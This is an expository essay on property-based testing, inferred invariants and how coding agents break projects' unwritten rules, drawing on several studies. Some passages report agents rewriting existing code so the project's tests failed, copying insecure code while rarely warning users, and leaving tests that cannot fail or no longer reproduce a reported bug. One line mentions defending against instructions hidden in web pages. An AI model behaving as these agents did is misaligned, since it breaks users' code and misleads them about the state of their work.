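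For a change that should preserve behaviour, the old code can serve as the reference. Suppose a change replaces the loop in `total(b, n)` with `sum(b)`. A property-based test can generate lists and values of `n` and compare the results of the two versions. If `n` can be anything from 0 to the length of the list, the test fails, and the simplest counterexample is the list [1] with `n` equal to 0, for which the old code returns 0 and the new code returns 1. If the generator always sets `n` to the length of the list, the test passes. Each result is correct under the precondition its generator encodes, but running the function cannot show which precondition its callers satisfy.

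### Tests over sequences of operations

Some invariants concern data that changes as a program runs, so a single call can't reveal a violation. For these, the generator draws a sequence of operations, and the test runs them in order and checks the invariant after each one. Hypothesis supports such tests and shrinks a failing sequence as it does any other input.

Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on StackAr, a textbook stack, and it inferred that every position above the top item is empty. StackAr is well suited to a sequence test, which would add items, remove them and empty the stack in random order. In the textbook's version, the method that empties the stack leaves old items in the array, so the shortest failing sequence is to add one item and then empty the stack. Nimmer and Ernst noticed this fault only because a condition they expected was missing from Daikon's output.

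The same test could refute Daikon's condition that items are never `null`. If the generator sometimes adds `null`, the condition fails within a few operations, but a caller may still rely on it.

### What is a pass worth?

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction p of the inputs a generator produces. If the generator draws inputs independently, the probability that n inputs all miss the fault is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability. Daikon uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether a condition could have held by chance.

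| Share of generated inputs that reveal the fault | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Passing the default 100 generated inputs rules out, with 95% confidence, faults that at least 3% of such inputs would reveal, but it is almost no evidence against rare faults.

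Hypothesis deliberately tries boundary values such as 0 and the empty list rather than drawing inputs independently, so it finds some rare faults sooner than the table suggests. A more serious problem is that p describes the generator's inputs, not the inputs users will supply. The surrogates in the Tiktoken case belong in the last row because Hypothesis' default text generator never produces them. A test using that generator would still pass on the unrepaired code after a million runs.

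A test can also pass because it is unable to fail. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, one of the agent's reports contains a test with its checks inside a block that catches every exception. A failed check in Python raises an exception, so the block discards the failure and the test always passes. The agent must have found that report's counterexample some other way. A simple safeguard is to run a new test once on a deliberately broken copy of the code and see whether it fails.

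### An agent that writes its own properties

Programmers have long said that finding good properties is the hardest part of property-based testing, so researchers turned to language models for help. Vikram and colleagues (2023) gave models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries and asked for Hypothesis tests. In the best setup, which used GPT-4, about 42% of the tests ran without error and passed, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. Their tool did not run or correct the tests it generated.

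Maaz and colleagues built an agent that does both. It is a written prompt for Claude Code, which in this study ran Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt has six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a function, a file or a module.
2. Read its code and documentation, and see how other code calls it.
3. Propose properties.
4. Write them as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests and examine each failure, and also check that each passing test is meaningful.
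6. Report the failures that seem to be real bugs.

The prompt lets the agent test only properties that are stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it, not ones that merely seem plausible. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure is reproducible, whether callers could really supply the input, and whether the property is in fact stated or implied in this way. If the failure appears to be a false alarm, the agent corrects the test and reruns it.

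These rules also work well for an agent learning a function's invariants before an edit. They require evidence and have the agent read the function's callers to learn its precondition. The prompt also recommends leaving out some valid inputs rather than including invalid ones, which prevents false alarms but makes rare faults easier to miss.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules of 100 Python packages. They sampled 70 of the packages at random from the 5,000 most downloaded and chose the other 30 from well-known packages. The agent wrote 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. Claude Opus 4.1 scored every report, Maaz and colleagues drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They judged 56% of the 50 valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers.

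The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both were experienced programmers with the code in front of them, so even people often find it unclear whether a violated property is a bug. Maaz and colleagues' estimate of about $10 per valid bug is optimistic, because it applies the sample's 56% validity rate to all the reports, including the lowest-scored fifth, which they left out of the sample.

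A better scoring rubric helped, and 18 of the 21 reports that received full marks under it were valid. Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to the developers, who merged three of the four proposed patches. One of the bugs was the dictionary fault. Another was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, where a function that draws from a distribution of positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Hypothesis' developers have since released the agent as a command for Claude Code.

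### Two reports about intended behaviour

The fifth bug they sent was in `dateutil`, a date-handling library. Its `easter` function calculates the date of Easter by one of three methods. The agent inferred that the result is always a Sunday in March or April. For 2480, method 1 gave Friday 19 April and method 2 gave Sunday 5 May, both of which violate this invariant.

According to dateutil's source documentation, method 1 gives a date in the old Julian calendar, and method 2 gives the same date converted to the modern Gregorian calendar. In 2480 the calendars will be 16 days apart, and 16 days after 19 April is 5 May, so both results refer to the same Sunday. Method 1 seemed to give a Friday because Python's date type treats every date as Gregorian. According to a comment in the code, method 2 can give dates in May.

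The agent assumed that the Easter function should always return a Sunday because it trusted what it knew about Easter more than the documentation. The rule that properties need evidence did not prevent this mistake, even though all the evidence against the property was in the function itself. The agent suggested a fix that raises an error if the result is not a Sunday. The Julian and Gregorian calendars are 13 days apart from 1900 to 2099, so the fix would have made method 1 fail for every year in that period. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed that it was confusing.

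The other report concerned `LookupDict`, a class in the library `requests`, which programmers use to fetch web pages. Its name and its inheritance from Python's `dict` indicate a dictionary, so the agent tested whether it behaves like one, and it doesn't. A `requests` user, michal-klimek, had shown this earlier with a short example. Storing the value 700 under the key `my_code` adds the key to the list of keys, but looking up `my_code` returns nothing, because the class replaces the normal lookup with one that reads the object's attributes.

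The maintainer had answered in that GitHub discussion, outside the code, that the class was not meant to work like a dictionary. This is a harder case than Easter because the agent had good evidence for its property. One maintainer had written earlier that the class includes all of the dictionary methods and that removing the inheritance would be wrong. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot tell a deliberate departure from a bug.

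### Measuring what the tests catch

Reviewing reports measures precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many bugs a real library contains. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 365 deliberately inserted bugs, spread across 100 problems from 40 Python libraries. Each bug violates a documented rule, but the library's own tests still pass. An agent receives the faulty library and its documentation and writes property-based tests. A bug counts as found if one of these tests fails on the faulty code and passes once that bug is removed.

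The inserted bugs closely resemble careless edits that pass every existing test, so the benchmark is a fair model of this problem. However, its rules are documented, so the agent has to read them and choose inputs but doesn't have to infer an unwritten rule. Jing and colleagues also selected bugs that a property-based test can detect. Recall on unwritten invariants would presumably be lower.

Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding an average of 83.4% of the bugs in each problem. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, at 42.1%. On average, the eight models in the original experiment found 66% of bugs that depend on a single condition, 60% of those that need several conditions at once, and 51% of those that involve several calls.

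Jing and colleagues also ran each model with an open-ended prompt that asked for a failing test and did not mention properties. Compared with this prompt, the property-based testing prompt changed recall by between −8.0 percentage points, for Grok 4.1 Fast, and +41.9 points, for Opus 4.8. With the open-ended prompt, Opus usually stopped after the first bug, so it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but all of them in only 12%. An intermediate prompt that told Opus to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, without listing kinds of property, produced almost all of the gain. Listing the kinds of property raised recall by about seven points for some other models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus. An agent that is about to edit code should therefore be asked for all the conditions the code should satisfy, not for one problem.

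When tests with the property-based prompt missed a bug, the cause was usually the generator. In a sample of these failures, 31% came from misusing Hypothesis' `assume`, which discards inputs that don't meet a condition, so the test never checked the inputs that would have revealed the bug. Another 31% came from drawing values from too narrow a range. Both are errors in the inferred precondition, and the test still passes, so the agent gets no warning. With the open-ended prompt, most failures came from wrong expected values.

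Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, found that the benchmark's documentation sometimes describes the inserted bugs outright, which inflates recall. They rebuilt the documentation from the libraries' websites, and Claude Opus 5 then found 85% of the bugs with a version of Maaz and colleagues' prompt and 88% with Shukla and colleagues' own. These figures count all the bugs together, whereas the 83.4% is an average over problems, so comparing them doesn't show how much the newer model improved.

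### Programs other than Python libraries

Hypothesis can easily generate the Python values that a Python function takes. Databases and compilers take text in their own languages, so a generator has to produce valid queries or programs. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested whether agents can meet this requirement. They ran the prompt of Maaz and colleagues on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They used Claude Opus 5 for most of the work. In a comparison, its tests reached more of the code than those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model with public weights.

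For example, users of the job scheduler cronie write lines that state when a command should run, and `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent used the manual to write a 92-line Python model of these rules, then compared its results with the times that cronie's own program lists. For a period starting on a Sunday, that program also listed midnight on Monday, which the rule excludes. No crash or error message would have revealed this mistake, and neither would a test that recorded the program's current output.

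Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs. Developers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 await an answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed independently, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks a property.

The low rejection rate describes reports sent only after a language model had sorted the failures and people had read and reproduced each bug. In a separate check of 30 unfiltered failures, only 9 (30%) were real. Tests by the older tool of Vikram and colleagues, run with the same model, had 4 real failures out of 30 (13%), though these samples are too small to establish a difference. An agent that treated every failing property as a fault in the code, or in its own edit, would be wrong most of the time.

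Naziri and colleagues also found that 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation, and 14% checked one stated in the code. The agent relied on written properties much more than it inferred them from behaviour, partly because its prompt requires evidence. The method is therefore less useful for unwritten rules than you might expect from the number of bugs it found.

A property-based test can also miss a violation if the program's output doesn't reveal it or if the test doesn't generate the inputs that cause it. Cronie's output, for example, does not show whether it has read a line as a job or as a setting, so the agent used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to find out. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so that an error would mean cronie had counted the line as another setting. In a test of a PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a failure,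 but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it, so anyone who kept only the test would see it pass.

### Properties from the requirements

In November 2026, Shukla and colleagues reported an experiment on 25 web applications that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 had built from written requirements. Claude Opus 5 first wrote down invariants from the requirements alone, then opened the code to find inputs that might break them. For comparison, the same model used the prompt of Maaz and colleagues and saw only the code.

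The two methods found 169 distinct bugs. The agent with the requirements found 126 and the agent with only the code found 113, which is not a significant difference. They had 70 bugs in common, so nearly 60% of the bugs were found by only one agent. Another instance of Claude Opus 5 decided which failures counted as bugs, without knowing which method had produced them. Shukla and colleagues checked 25 of its verdicts by hand and agreed that all 25 were real defects.

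The bugs that only one method found differed in kind. About 61% of those found only from the requirements were wrong results or wrong states. For example, following a public account in a photo-sharing application should take effect at once, but it did not if the user had asked to follow the account while it was still private, because the old request stayed pending. A test that created two new accounts would have missed this bug, but the agent tried six different histories between the two accounts.

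Almost half of the bugs that only the code revealed involved badly handled inputs. In one application, a form checked a new username as typed, but the program stored a standardised version of it. A user with certain special characters in the name could register but not log in. The requirements did not mention this, and the agent inferred from two pieces of code that the checked name and the stored name should match. The mismatch resembles the contradictory beliefs that Engler and colleagues looked for in Linux.

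As in Linux, you can't tell from a contradiction alone which side is wrong. In a chat application, the requirements let a member with the right permission remove anyone who does not outrank them, including members of equal rank. The server applied this rule correctly, but the code that decides whether to show the "remove" button did not allow equal ranks. Both agents noticed the conflict. The agent that had seen only the code suggested changing the server to match the button, which would have broken the server's correct check.

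### A condition can hold without mattering

Suppose an agent examines the repaired `slice_dictionary` and infers that the chunks preserve the order of the keys. Python dictionaries keep their keys in the order they were added, and the function reads them in that order, so a test of this condition would pass however many inputs it tried. Passing shows that the condition is probably true of the code, but not whether any caller depends on it or whether the order is accidental and a faster version could drop it. If someone later changed the order, the test would fail whether or not the order mattered to any caller.

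Conditions an agent derives from the code are especially likely to pass because they describe what the code already does. In the chat application, a test that members of equal rank never see the "remove" button would pass on the faulty code and fail once someone fixed the bug.

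## Which inferred regularities must a change preserve?

Whether a change has to keep the key order of `slice_dictionary` depends on what kind of regularity that order is. A regularity is any condition the code satisfies or pattern it follows. It is a commitment if the project has to keep it for somebody who relies on it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is an accident if nobody would mind losing it, and a mistake if the code ought to behave differently. The bound of 7 to 13 that Daikon reported for `total` was a regularity only of the test arrays, not of the code. Inferring a regularity does not show whether it is a commitment, an accident or a mistake.

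### Three companies with the same code

Suppose a grocer, a bookshop and a medical supplier all run this function, with the same tests:

```python
def export_orders(orders):
    return [format_line(order) for order in orders]
```

A program turns each customer's order into a line of text and keeps the lines in the sequence the orders arrived. An agent proposes a faster version that formats many orders at once and outputs each line as soon as it is ready, which scrambles the sequence.

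The grocer's staff pack from the top of the list so that the oldest orders leave first. The sequence is therefore a commitment, and the change would leave some customers waiting. The bookshop loads the lines into a database that sorts them itself, so the sequence is an accident and the change is an improvement. The medical supplier has promised hospitals that their orders go first, but the programmer forgot this, so the current sequence is a mistake and the changed one would also be wrong.

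No procedure that sees only the code can tell these cases apart:

1. A procedure that receives only the code gives the same answer whenever it receives the same code.
2. The three companies have the same code, so they get the same answer.
3. The right answers are "keep the sequence", "drop it if you like" and "replace it".
4. Any single answer is therefore wrong for two of the three companies.

Guessing at random does not help. If the procedure gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1, its average chance of being right is (a + b + c)/3, or one in three. Running the tests does not help, because the same code on the same inputs produces the same recorded values. A more capable model does not help either, because the missing fact is not in its input. The argument therefore covers Daikon, majority counts, proofs and property-based tests.

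Facts from outside the function can settle whether a change must preserve the sequence of the lines. The grocer's packing program, which calls `export_orders`, may print the list from top to bottom. The project's history may include a commit that restored the sequence after complaints about late deliveries. The bookshop's production data would show that the database receives the lines and nothing else reads them. The medical supplier's promise may be in a contract that only the sales staff have seen, so the agent would have to find the document or ask whoever is responsible for the function.

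### Do names and comments settle the matter?

Names, comments and documentation in real code often make it obvious which regularities a change must preserve. If the grocer's function were called `export_oldest_first`, an agent would know to keep the order. A comment explains Tiktoken's surrogate repair, and dateutil's documentation would have prevented the false report about Easter.

But names and comments are part of the code, so three companies could share those too. They make one answer more likely without guaranteeing it, and how much more likely depends on what the writer knew. Many regularities also have no comment because the programmer never thought about them. For example, whoever wrote `export_orders` didn't have to do anything extra to get the sequence, because it comes from the way Python builds a list.

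Code can depend on behavior even when the developers have said in a comment that it may change. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes GoodFastHash, a function that turns data into numbers for fast lookup. Its developers stated in a comment that they intended to change the calculation from time to time. Even so, some tests came to need a stable order, and some production systems used the numbers as lasting labels for stored data. These dependencies obstructed later improvements to the function. An agent that read the comment would have correctly concluded that the developers hadn't promised to keep the calculation the same, but it could have broken production systems by changing it.

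### Hyrum's law

Hyrum's law is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer. As *Software Engineering at Google* puts it, once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation guarantees. Observable behaviour is anything a user can notice from outside, such as the order of results, the wording of an error message or the time a call takes. By this law, users come to rely on accidental behaviour without anyone deciding that they should.

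The law is a rule of thumb from experience, and it depends on the number of users. If a function has three callers, all in the same repository, an agent can read them to find out what they rely on. If thousands of outside programs call it, the agent should assume that someone relies on almost anything the function does.

A change also need not preserve every behavior that other code relies on. Google's engineers weigh the likely breakage against the value of the change. They give the example of a hash table, which stores items in an order that looks arbitrary. A script that will run once can safely depend on that order, but a program that has to last for years cannot, since somebody will eventually have a good reason to change the order. Whether such code is acceptable thus depends on how long people will use it, which is another fact the code doesn't show.

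The designers of the Go programming language tried to stop users from relying on such an accident. According to the release notes for Go 1, the language had not defined the order in which a loop visits the entries of a map, Go's equivalent of a Python dictionary, and the order differed between kinds of hardware. A test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. Go 1 therefore defined the order as unpredictable, even when the same loop runs twice on the same map, so that code that depended on the order would break early and the developers could improve how maps work. The developers found a few such dependencies in Go's own standard code.

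Go 1.1 introduced a new implementation of maps that, by oversight, did not randomise the iteration order of maps with eight or fewer entries, although the documented rule still guaranteed no order. ianlancetaylor (2013) pointed out in *runtime* that people who wrote tests with small maps sometimes did not notice that they depended on a consistent order, and their tests failed under another Go compiler. Go 1.3 restored the random order to expose these errors. An invariant detector running on Go 1.1 could have reported that the order of a small map never changes, and every run on that machine would have been consistent with that report.

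Randomising does not fully prevent the dependence that Hyrum's law describes, because code can rely on the randomness itself. Google's engineers know of code that uses the varying order of a hash table as a crude source of random numbers, and that code would break if the order became fixed. In 2019 the Go project deleted a line about random order from an article because some readers had taken it to mean that every order was equally likely.

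### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. An agent's patch can behave differently from the developers' reference solution in many ways, and only some of the differences are faults. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study whose reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong and could not judge most of them either way. The paper's system, TestJack, writes extra tests for patches that pass a benchmark, so it needs a rule for what those tests may require. The paper divides the behavior of the reference solution that the benchmark doesn't test into three kinds.

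| Kind of behaviour | Where it comes from | Must a patch reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The task description requires it explicitly | Yes |
| Implied | It follows from the description and the project's documented behaviour | Yes, if a reader could infer it |
| Incidental | The developer chose it and the description leaves it open | No |

The difficult cases are among the implied behaviours, because what a description implies depends on the reader's background knowledge. An author may leave out a requirement that seems obvious, and a reader without the same background has no way to know about it.

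One task concerned Textual, a library for building text interfaces. A log window should scroll to new entries only if the user is already at the end, and the task asked for a flag named `is_following_end`. When the window is at the end but automatic scrolling is off, the flag could be true because of the window's position, or false because the window will not follow new entries. The reference solution made it false. All 30 patches that Yao and colleagues examined made it true and passed the benchmark's tests, which checked the initial value only with automatic scrolling on.

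In such cases, TestJack attributes the problem to the task description instead of the patches if a requirement is unstated and more than half of the models that solved the task usually skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had underspecified descriptions, although people had written the tasks from scratch for the benchmark. Even carefully written text left requirements unclear in about a quarter of the tasks, which is further evidence against relying on names and comments alone.

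Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the count is imperfect. Models may understand a requirement and skip it because no test checks for it, or they may all misread the text in the same way. The count measures what readers infer, which can differ from what the owner wants, as in the Textual case, where the count was 30 to 0 against the owner's reading.

For an agent changing a program, the existing code takes the place of the reference solution, and whatever people have written about the project takes the place of the task description. The categories then correspond well to commitments and accidents, but they leave no room for mistakes, because Yao and colleagues assume that the reference solution does everything the task requires. That assumption isn't safe for old code. The medical supplier's sequence would count as incidental until somebody found the promise to the hospitals, which would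 show that the code didn't do everything required of it.

### Agents that copy mistakes

Coding agents often treat a mistake in the surrounding code as a pattern to follow. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured this with 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. They removed code that had once contained a known memory error and asked an agent to rewrite it. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check. The agent's code counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error no longer did.

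One task came from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file's path by adding two bytes to a fixed-size array, so it had an unwritten precondition that the array has room for them. A neighbouring file does the same job for another type of card. When that file checked the length first, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the check. When the file had no such check, the model wrote that the neighbouring code matched the requested behaviour, copied it, and produced a program that crashed on the test input.

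Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time in secure surroundings and 42% in insecure ones. That gap of 49 percentage points was the largest among the five models, and the average was 35.4. An added instruction could widen or narrow it:

| Instruction added to the task | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 |
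| Be careful with existing code, or a general reminder about security | 11 to 32 |

The same habit of copying surrounding code helps when that code is good. In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications next to finished ones that they did not need to use. On average, the share of applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, rather than to follow its style, made them copy less overall, which reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones.

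The agents often knew enough to avoid the error. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable patches by three of the models, continued the conversation that had produced each one, and asked whether the code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate continuation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited another place in the project with a similar flaw in 76.5% of their answers. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable patches, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra had never done so.

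An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but the experiment supports this one, because only the security of the similar code differed within each pair. Sun and colleagues asked the agents only about patches that contained the flaw, so the 69.9% figure does not show how often the agents would find fault with sound code. A review after each edit would probably catch many copied mistakes, but the number of false alarms is unknown.

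### Agents that follow outdated instructions

Agents can also trust instructions that no longer match the code. Many projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read before they start work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Some large projects update theirs late. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard from version 18 to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still listed version 18 for 13 days.

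Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages while every module used Python's logging system. Each project had passing tests and a request for a new feature that involved four or five such choices. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total.

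Without further guidance, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex CLI pointed it out in only two of its 80. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of them. In one of these runs, it replaced a set of named constants with plain text values, as the file specified, and the tests failed because the constants were gone.

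In the second condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs. They never rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The agent software delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of the agent. The added sentence works because it is also an instruction. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary how the file was delivered.

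The sentence won't work for every project, because the file was the outdated source in all of these. If a team decides to replace `print` with logging and writes down the new rule before converting the old modules, the same sentence would lead the agent to add more calls to `print`. It also makes the agent defer more to existing code, and the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments already deferred too much to insecure code. The sentence's request to report each inconsistency is more broadly useful, because it helps whichever source is wrong.

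Xu and Wu also distinguish rules from descriptions, and an agent can apply this distinction to any instruction. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so nothing in the code can make it false, whereas "We use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check by reading the code. People write both as commands, so a description that has become false still looks like a rule.

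### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The function, its tests and their runs | That the regularity exists, or that an input breaks it | Whether anyone needs it |
| Similar code nearby | How the project usually does the job | Whether the usual way is right |
| Callers | That a particular caller relies on the behaviour | That no caller outside the repository does |
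| History | Why somebody introduced the behaviour | Whether the reason still applies |
| Documentation, comments and instruction files | What the writer intended or promised at the time | Whether the text is still true, or whether users rely on more than it promises |
| Production data | Which inputs and uses really occur | Which will occur later, or whether the results are the intended ones |
| The owner | What the project is willing to promise | What users rely on without the owner's knowledge |

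It is easier to show that somebody relies on a behaviour than that nobody does. One caller that reads a list from the top is enough to show that the list's order matters. To show that the order doesn't matter, an agent has to account for every use of the list, which is possible inside one company but practically impossible for a public software library.

Unlike the other sources of evidence, the owner can also decide whether a regularity must be preserved. The grocer could announce that the sequence is no longer guaranteed, give the packing staff time to adapt, and then accept the faster version. But an owner's attention is limited, so an agent can't ask about every regularity it finds. It should ask when the other sources conflict, or when a wrong guess would do serious damage and be hard to reverse.

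When an agent can't find out whether a regularity in old code is an accident or a commitment, the safer choice is usually to keep the behaviour and mention it to the user. Keeping an accident makes the code somewhat slower or less tidy, as it did for GoodFastHash, while breaking a commitment can harm people who don't expect the change. New code has no users yet, so there is much less reason to repeat a pattern that looks wrong. Nobody could have relied on the missing length check in the new OpenSC function, for example. New code that people reach through an existing function, as in the Tiktoken case, is an exception.

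## How often do coding agents break unwritten rules?

In the most direct measurement available, coding agents broke at least one of a project's unwritten rules in 36% to 43% of their patches. Developers had stated these rules while reviewing each other's code, and the rules cover design as well as behaviour. None of the 2026 studies closest to this question counts broken invariants separately. Averaging the studies' percentages makes little sense because they differ in how an agent could have learned the rules and in who judged the patches.

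### Rules from code reviews

Before a project merges a change, other developers usually review and comment on it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, April 2026) turned these discussions into a benchmark named SWE-Shield. A language model read the comments six at a time and summarised each suggestion with its reason. It then checked whether the final code followed the suggestion, and combined suggestions about the same problem into rules, which Yu and colleagues call design constraints.

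One constraint is that a file-locking function in the web framework Django should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error Python raises when another program already holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a broader class that includes unrelated failures, so the function could hide those failures.

The benchmark has 495 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from six projects, with 1,787 constraints. The issues come from two older benchmarks that grade patches only by running tests. Two annotators checked all 2,458 candidate pairings of an issue with a constraint and discarded 671. Yu and colleagues then tested seven combinations of agent software and models from 2025.

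| Agent and model | Issues from | Passed the tests | Share of passing patches that met every applicable constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 13% | 35% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | SWE-bench Pro | 18% | 41% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | SWE-bench Pro | 30% | 45% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 43% | 53% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 36% |
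| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 41% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 77% | 45% |

In six of the seven combinations, fewer than half of the passing patches met every constraint. Some of the remaining patches broke no constraint because none applied to them, but the published breakdown counts them with the violations. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures imply that between 18% and 47% of the passing patches broke a constraint.

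Agents break any given rule less often than they break at least one rule in a patch. An issue has 3.6 constraints on average. If all of them applied and an agent broke each one independently, a 40% chance of breaking at least one would mean about a 13% chance of breaking each. That is just above the 4% to 12% of behavioural norms that unaided agents missed in He and colleagues' RepoNorm study.

Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches in SWE-agent, 53% of those that passed the tests met every constraint, compared with 48% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and it never exceeded 0.12. A project therefore can't use its test results to estimate how well an agent follows rules the tests don't cover.

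### The Django query that passed

One issue in SWE-Shield concerns a Django query that returned duplicates. A developer fixed it by adding `distinct()`, which asks the database for unique results, and the project accepted the change because it passed every test. Other developers later found that the change did not work properly with PostgreSQL and reverted it. The issue stayed open for almost ten years. In the pull request that closed it, reviewers compared `distinct()` with two alternatives and chose `Exists()`, which makes the database check whether a match exists.

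Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro received the same issue and added `distinct()`, the fix the project had already tried and reverted. The patch passed all the benchmark's tests.

The reversal is a grade-one trace, since an agent could have found it by searching the project's history. The reviewers' comparison is harder to recover because it took place in the pull request that solved the issue, after the version of the code that the agent received. Yu and colleagues collected constraints from such pull requests as well as from older ones, so some of their constraints were grade three for the agent, known only to the maintainers, unless the existing code already followed them. Yu and colleagues do not report how many. Counting violations of these constraints is fair when judging whether the maintainers would accept the patch, but not when judging whether the agent was careless.

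### How far to trust the judge

Three language models judged whether each patch satisfied a constraint, violated it or fell outside its scope, and the majority decided. Yu and colleagues report that at least two of the three agreed in 95% of cases, but three judges choosing labels at random would do so 78% of the time. As a more useful check, two experienced developers reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them, so roughly one verdict in five may be wrong. Yu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, but kappa cannot exceed about 0.75 with 80.8% agreement on three labels.

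Random errors by the judge would also make the link between tests and constraints look weaker than it is. If 19% of the verdicts were wrong at random, a true V of 0.19 would appear as 0.12. Even 0.19 is a weak association, so the main finding holds. The violation rate is less secure, because Yu and colleagues do not report one for human developers. They noticed that some patches the projects had merged also broke relevant constraints.

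The researchers then gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches that broke a constraint fell by at most 6.35 percentage points, from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stayed above 30% for every model. In one case the agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but its patch still used its own version in some situations. All the models except GPT-5 also passed the tests less often after revising. Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judge, which no revision could remove.

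### What maintainers would reject

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a review by four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They examined 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

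After an adjustment for strict reviewing, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. To make this adjustment, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests.

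Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's standards. Of these, breaking other code comes closest to violating an invariant. METR published the split between these reasons as a chart without percentages, so there is no exact count of rejections for broken code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Code quality was also a large category. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality, and that GPT-5 was much weaker there than Anthropic's models.

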